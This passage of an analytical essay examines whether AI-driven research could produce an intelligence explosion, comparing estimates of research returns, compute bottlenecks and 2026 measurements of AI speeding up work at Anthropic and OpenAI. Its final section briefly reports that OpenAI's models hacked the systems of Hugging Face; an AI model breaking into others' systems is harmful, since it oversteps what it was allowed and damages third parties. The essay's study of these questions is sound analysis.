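Several groups have estimated r for software. Forethought, whose case for a software explosion came up earlier, published two relevant studies in 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates in the same year, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had done so in 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts their results side by side:

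| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for a third subfield of AI was wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values suggest acceleration, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. The rows are also not fully independent, since Davidson worked on two of the studies and two of the estimates concern computer vision.

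Language modeling is the most relevant field and has the highest central estimate of r. But its developers also increased computing power very quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this probably inflates the estimate. If an algorithm helps much more at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, some of the apparent return to research effort comes from bigger computers, and researchers with fixed hardware would not get that part.

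Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and this omission would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the research workforce by the number of people who had published papers in a field. If the true workforce had grown only half as fast as the number of authors, r would be twice as high as they calculated. The existing estimates for AI also use training efficiency, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends most directly on how much compute each one needs to run.

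### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if these estimates stayed constant. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A would then take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which would take roughly 17 months if the first took 4.5 months.

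The value λ = 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas researchers usually get in each other's way. But the result doesn't depend much on λ. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

It depends much more on r. If r were 1.07, close to an estimate by Tadepalli discussed below, and λ were 1, software would have to double about 51 times, a two-quadrillion-fold improvement, before progress became ten times faster. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, and at r = 1.07 this would probably happen long before anyone noticed a dramatic acceleration. At r = 1.39, software would have to become only about 370 times better for progress to become ten times faster.

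The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AI systems replace the human researchers, which could be large. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than present ones.

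Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If that workforce grew a thousandfold, to millions, and λ were 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster (1000^1.4), which I doubt anyone believes. Economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues accept that the equations may not hold for enormous amounts of labour, partly because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Another likely reason is that millions of researchers would share the same computers for their experiments.

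### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Researchers need compute, or computing power, to test their ideas. If the supply is fixed, the effect of adding researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into total research effort F. With equal weights, their formula is

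F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

(At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L.) Starting from K = L = 1, suppose that the labour increases and the compute does not:

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.9 | if σ = 1 | if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

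When σ is above 1, labour is a good substitute for compute. For instance, researchers might run fewer experiments and design them more carefully. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and no amount of labour can raise research effort above a ceiling.

The conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is greater than 1, software growth accelerates without limit when r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, only the labour part of research effort grows, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without AI.

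These conditions concern growth that accelerates forever. As with P≠NP, a limit that binds eventually may not bind soon. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original effort, and ten thousand times as much labour yields 32 times the effort. That could produce a great deal of progress before the bottleneck severely limited further gains. At σ = 0.5, the same increase in labour can't even double the effort, so it matters a lot how far σ is below 1.

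### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per company per year, for a total of 27. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1%, σ is 2.

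The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If it is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and scarce compute would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the input they counted from compute to the number of experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. Researchers may need a certain number of these, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute and its largest run takes 100. It can run ten full-scale experiments. If both numbers grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because the training runs grew so much.

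With frontier experiments as the input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs to be useful.

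More efficient algorithms alone do not solve the problem. They increase what the company can do with its research compute and its training compute by the same factor, so it can still run only ten full-scale experiments. Researchers could get around this limit by learning to predict large-scale results from small tests. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the company could run 10,000 instead of ten. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate would not change the conditions for an explosion, so artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

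Chan and colleagues note that AI researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and they expect that better methods of extrapolation are possible. But small experiments can mislead. A team that had tested the Transformer only at small scale would have badly underestimated it, because its advantage grew with scale.

We can't tell from the data which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages.

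The first estimate is also less secure than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions compute is a bottleneck if σ is below 1. An estimate of 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure which side the true value is on. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis also changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This counts somewhat in favour of the bottleneck.

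### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI research could also run short of training data. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that its supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers now get around this in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This approach also suits much of AI research, but it suits biology less well because feedback there is often slow, noisy or expensive. An intelligence explosion that depended on this approach might therefore produce excellent AI researchers well before excellent biologists.

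Tasks that resist automation are a different kind of bottleneck, like the slow part of the algorithm in Thorstad's example. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson and other economists in which automating both software and hardware research could still produce an explosion despite such tasks, if the automation proceeded quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest.

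Training runs also take time, currently three months or more. In the calculation where each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The third would take 2.6 months, which is less than one training run, and the ninth about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to make most of their improvements without training new models from scratch.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the time spent on training. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through further training, and more efficient methods can shorten training runs. It is unclear how much time either could save. A fixed minimum time for each generation would rule out infinite growth by a finite date, but a minimum of a few weeks would still allow very fast progress by historical standards.

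### Why efficiency and capability both matter

The basic model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The basic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli rightly finds implausible.

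His own model divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The number of human researchers, L, is fixed, and so is the compute that runs the AI researchers.

The tasks are complements, so slow progress on some of them holds back the rest. The elasticity τ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily output on one task can make up for a lack of output on another. Tadepalli also calls it σ, but this paragraph uses τ to distinguish it from the elasticity between labour and experimental compute.

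The condition for an explosion then follows in four steps:

1. As software improves, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks like A^(−μ). Humans can concentrate on what remains, but even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed L × A^(μ/(1−τ)).
2. The supply of AI labour grows like A^η. Total effort can't exceed the human and AI labour combined, so it can't outgrow A^η for long.
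3. The growth rate of software is proportional to (research effort)^λ × A^(−β). It keeps rising only if the first factor grows faster than the second factor falls.
4. Since research effort has to stay below both ceilings, both must rise fast enough. An explosion therefore requires λη > β *and* λμ/(1−τ) > β.

Tadepalli proves that these two conditions are also sufficient within the model. He expresses them as two returns, each of which has to exceed 1:

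- efficiency returns = λη/β;
- capability returns = λμ/((1−τ)β).

The first is the familiar r, applied to the efficiency of running AI systems. The smaller of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

Efficiency is not enough without progress in capability, because the tasks that only humans can do limit total research effort. Suppose that AI can do half the tasks and that τ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Unlimited AI labour could then raise research effort to at most about six times what the humans could achieve alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

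Greater capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work, so each task gets less computing power. In effect, the number of artificial researchers stops growing, and when ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

In this model, some share of tasks always remains for humans. An explosion could still happen if that share shrinks quickly enough, a useful condition because researchers can observe the speed of automation now.

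### Are both kinds of progress fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates the two returns from recent growth rates. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, a factor of about 2.5. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year in the same units, a factor of about 2.4. Efficiency returns are the ratio of these rates, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, which is just above the threshold.

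Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and assumes that AI can do every shorter task and no longer ones. The horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still required humans. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

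The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability is sufficient | 37% |
| Only efficiency is sufficient | 7% |
| Neither is sufficient | 7% |

The 49% share depends on the ranges he chose, so he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it gave the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

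That rate depends heavily on how he combined his sources. He gave half the weight to a study of the falling cost of running open models, which alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. One of the other three estimates covers only gains that don't depend on the scale of computation, and alone it would give about 0.1. Slightly different weights on the four estimates could easily move 1.07 below 1.

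The capability result of 3.45 is also less robust than it looks. The estimate that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work relies on 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had started from one hour instead of four, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. The value of τ comes from models of the wider economy because nobody has measured it for AI research. Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

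The model does not include compute for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe could stop the explosion even if both conditions hold. Tadepalli does consider an alternative measure of research input that includes experimental compute. This measure grew by about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which would reduce the efficiency returns to 0.8.

The model also doesn't fully account for an AI system becoming better than the best human at choosing research directions, which could make an explosion more likely. Tadepalli would count this only as greater efficiency on that task, as if the system were doing ordinary work with fewer resources.

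## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

The growth models mostly describe research that AI systems do by themselves. In 2026 AI systems did only part of the work, and several companies and outside researchers tried to measure how much this sped up AI progress.

In an intelligence explosion, better AI would raise the *rate* of progress as well as the level of capability. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year until a new coding assistant raises the rate to 20. If the rate then stays at 20, the assistant has sped up progress only once. An explosion would require the better AI that results to raise the rate again, to perhaps 27, and its successors to keep raising it.

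A rising rate of progress would not be enough evidence either, because companies keep adding staff and computing power, which would have this effect even if AI contributed nothing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, a much stronger condition than Chalmers's argument requires.

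### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

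In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led on more than 90%, and it did none of the work fully autonomously. (Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March, which would make it slightly faster.)

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change in how people work. If a researcher used to give an AI system five instructions for a task and now gives one, the task may move from AL3 to AL4 even though the researcher saves only a few minutes. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and describes it as a prototype.

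The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds the work up. If AI did 26% of a team's work without taking any of people's time, and gave no help with the rest, the team would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since people have to supervise the work it leads.

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This mainly measures engineering, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes from research. The number of lines each engineer merged per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more lines don't necessarily make a program better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has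 become the constraint, the kind of bottleneck Thorstad predicted.

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But the comparison was about choosing the next step of a project, and a system could be good at that without being good at choosing projects.

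OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The restriction to well-defined tasks matters because a person has to do some of the research to define them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

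Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. A day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day that produces a discovery, so the ratio doesn't mean that each human researcher has gained the equivalent of three more.

Spending is better evidence that the agents are useful, because companies have other uses for the money. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows only that researchers found the agents worth using, and some of it may have gone to work they would otherwise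 not have bothered to do.

AI systems still do some tasks badly. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. If one person has to fix every project that gets stuck, adding more agents will mostly produce more stuck projects.

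### From productivity to progress

Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers gave figures of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers are hard to trust. An influential study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them less productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which criticises an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

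Even if researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because experiments would still take time and computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, if each researcher did everything five times as fast. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that about an eightfold gain would be needed.

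These estimates can be compared by assuming that the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of researchers:

| Gain in researchers' speed needed to double progress | Speed of progress if researchers work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |

So even with a generous figure for productivity, progress would be less than twice as fast on all three estimates. If researchers worked only twice as fast, progress would be 1.1 to 1.35 times as fast.

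This fits Anthropic's own judgement in August 2026, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Todd similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

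Anthropic was assessing its own work, and "not twice as fast" could still mean a substantial speedup. If progress were 1.5 times as fast, a company would do three years of research in two. METR similarly thought the earlier report had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

### Has the capability index bent upwards?

If AI is making research much faster, this should eventually show up in what new models can do. One way to check is with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses a method that Ho and colleagues found can detect rapid accelerations.

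Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. But these changes came at about the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. They also came before coding agents were widely used, so AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused them. Since then, the index has risen at a fairly steady rate.

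Mythos Preview may be an exception. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, on which its models improved by about 15.5 points a year until progress accelerated. If the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, the new rate is 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the old one. If it began with Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the new rate is 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the old one. There are too few models after the acceleration to establish a new trend, since the rate depends so much on which model is taken as the starting point.

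Another possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model than the Opus series, in which case more computing power could account for part of the jump. Ramez Naam, whose N² argument came up earlier, tried to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though at least one score in his graph did not match the published figure. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, reports that Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. It adds that most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain.

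The steady slope is weaker evidence against an AI-driven speed-up than it may appear. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they add about 7 points a year. If training compute also grows four- or fivefold each year, it adds another 9 or 10, bringing the total close to the index's actual yearly rise.

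If AI made algorithmic research 30% faster and changed nothing else, the index would rise by about two extra points a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, has an uncertainty range almost seven points wide, so the extra progress could take about three years to exceed the uncertainty in a single model's score. If research became twice as fast, the index would gain about seven extra points a year, and the change would be visible much sooner. The index can therefore help rule out a large acceleration, but not the modest one that Anthropic's staff may already be experiencing.

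The index also lags, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what it contributes once researchers use it. The agents that OpenAI's researchers used heavily in August 2026 can affect only the scores of later models.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. In their model, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three responses has to exceed 1:

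return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is similar to r, except that research effort here also includes the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both assumed to have grown about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The last response is the 6.5 index points mentioned above.

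There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort. To meet the condition, each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 ≈ 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see why 15% is the threshold, suppose someone discovers an algorithm that is 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.62 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, effort rises by nearly 10%, which eventually yields another efficiency gain of about 10%, and so on without end. If each point raises effort by only 9%, the next gain is about 5.5%, the one after that is about 3%, and the whole series adds up to about 24%. This is McDermott's problem of shrinking gains, illustrated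 with numbers from AI research.

The 9% figure is their rough estimate of the productivity gain per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. For a 15% gain per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

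Some corrections would weaken the estimated feedback. If productivity only doubled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 4.4%. Engineers' labour is also just one input to research, so total research effort must have risen by less than their productivity. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

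Other corrections work in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average, and the later models probably helped much more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

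The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If the rate is sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly the estimated effect. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. We can't tell from the index which rate is right. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and training compute didn't grow, the index would rise 15 points a year, about the same as the observed rise.

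A second method in the same paper gives a more sceptical answer. If companies divide their budgets sensibly between staff, experiments and AI researchers, the share they spend on AI researchers shows how much research effort depends on them. The paper cites estimates which imply that one more index point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers of the old quality. Even at 30%, each point would raise total research effort by 15% only if companies spent about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers.

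No company has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with what companies spend on staff and experiments. The estimates of what an index point is worth come from older models, and budgets may not yet reflect what the newest systems can do. Still, the method has the considerable advantage of not relying on engineers' reports of how productive they feel.

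AI is probably speeding up AI research, but it is more likely than not that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. The second judgement is much less secure than comparing 9% with 15% might suggest. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

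### Would an acceleration last?

Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary burst of growth. For instance, if two parts of training each use half the resources and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

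AI systems may also make the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that several observers think agents have so far picked only low-hanging fruit. If this continues, each new model might bring a burst of improvements, followed by a wait until a more capable model can make harder ones.

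An acceleration might also last but remain narrow. Skill at tasks with quickly checkable results, such as programming, could be enough to keep algorithmic research accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode without a matching increase in H. A narrow system might still discover a general method, such as one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, and broader capabilities could then catch up.

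Forecasters disagreed about how soon this might happen. In August 2025, METR reported that experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, since a system might build a successor without tripling the speed of progress.

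### Deciding to slow down

Chalmers thought that a motivational defeater, such as a decision not to continue, was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, and in 2026 some people at the leading companies began to argue for slowing down. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to Clark. OpenAI also admitted, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. These are weak defeaters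 so far, because such a pause delays research without preventing it, and President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company leads. If the companies did slow down together, slower growth in a capability index would no longer be good evidence of diminishing returns. It would not count against Chalmers either, because his conclusion applies only when nobody decides to stop.
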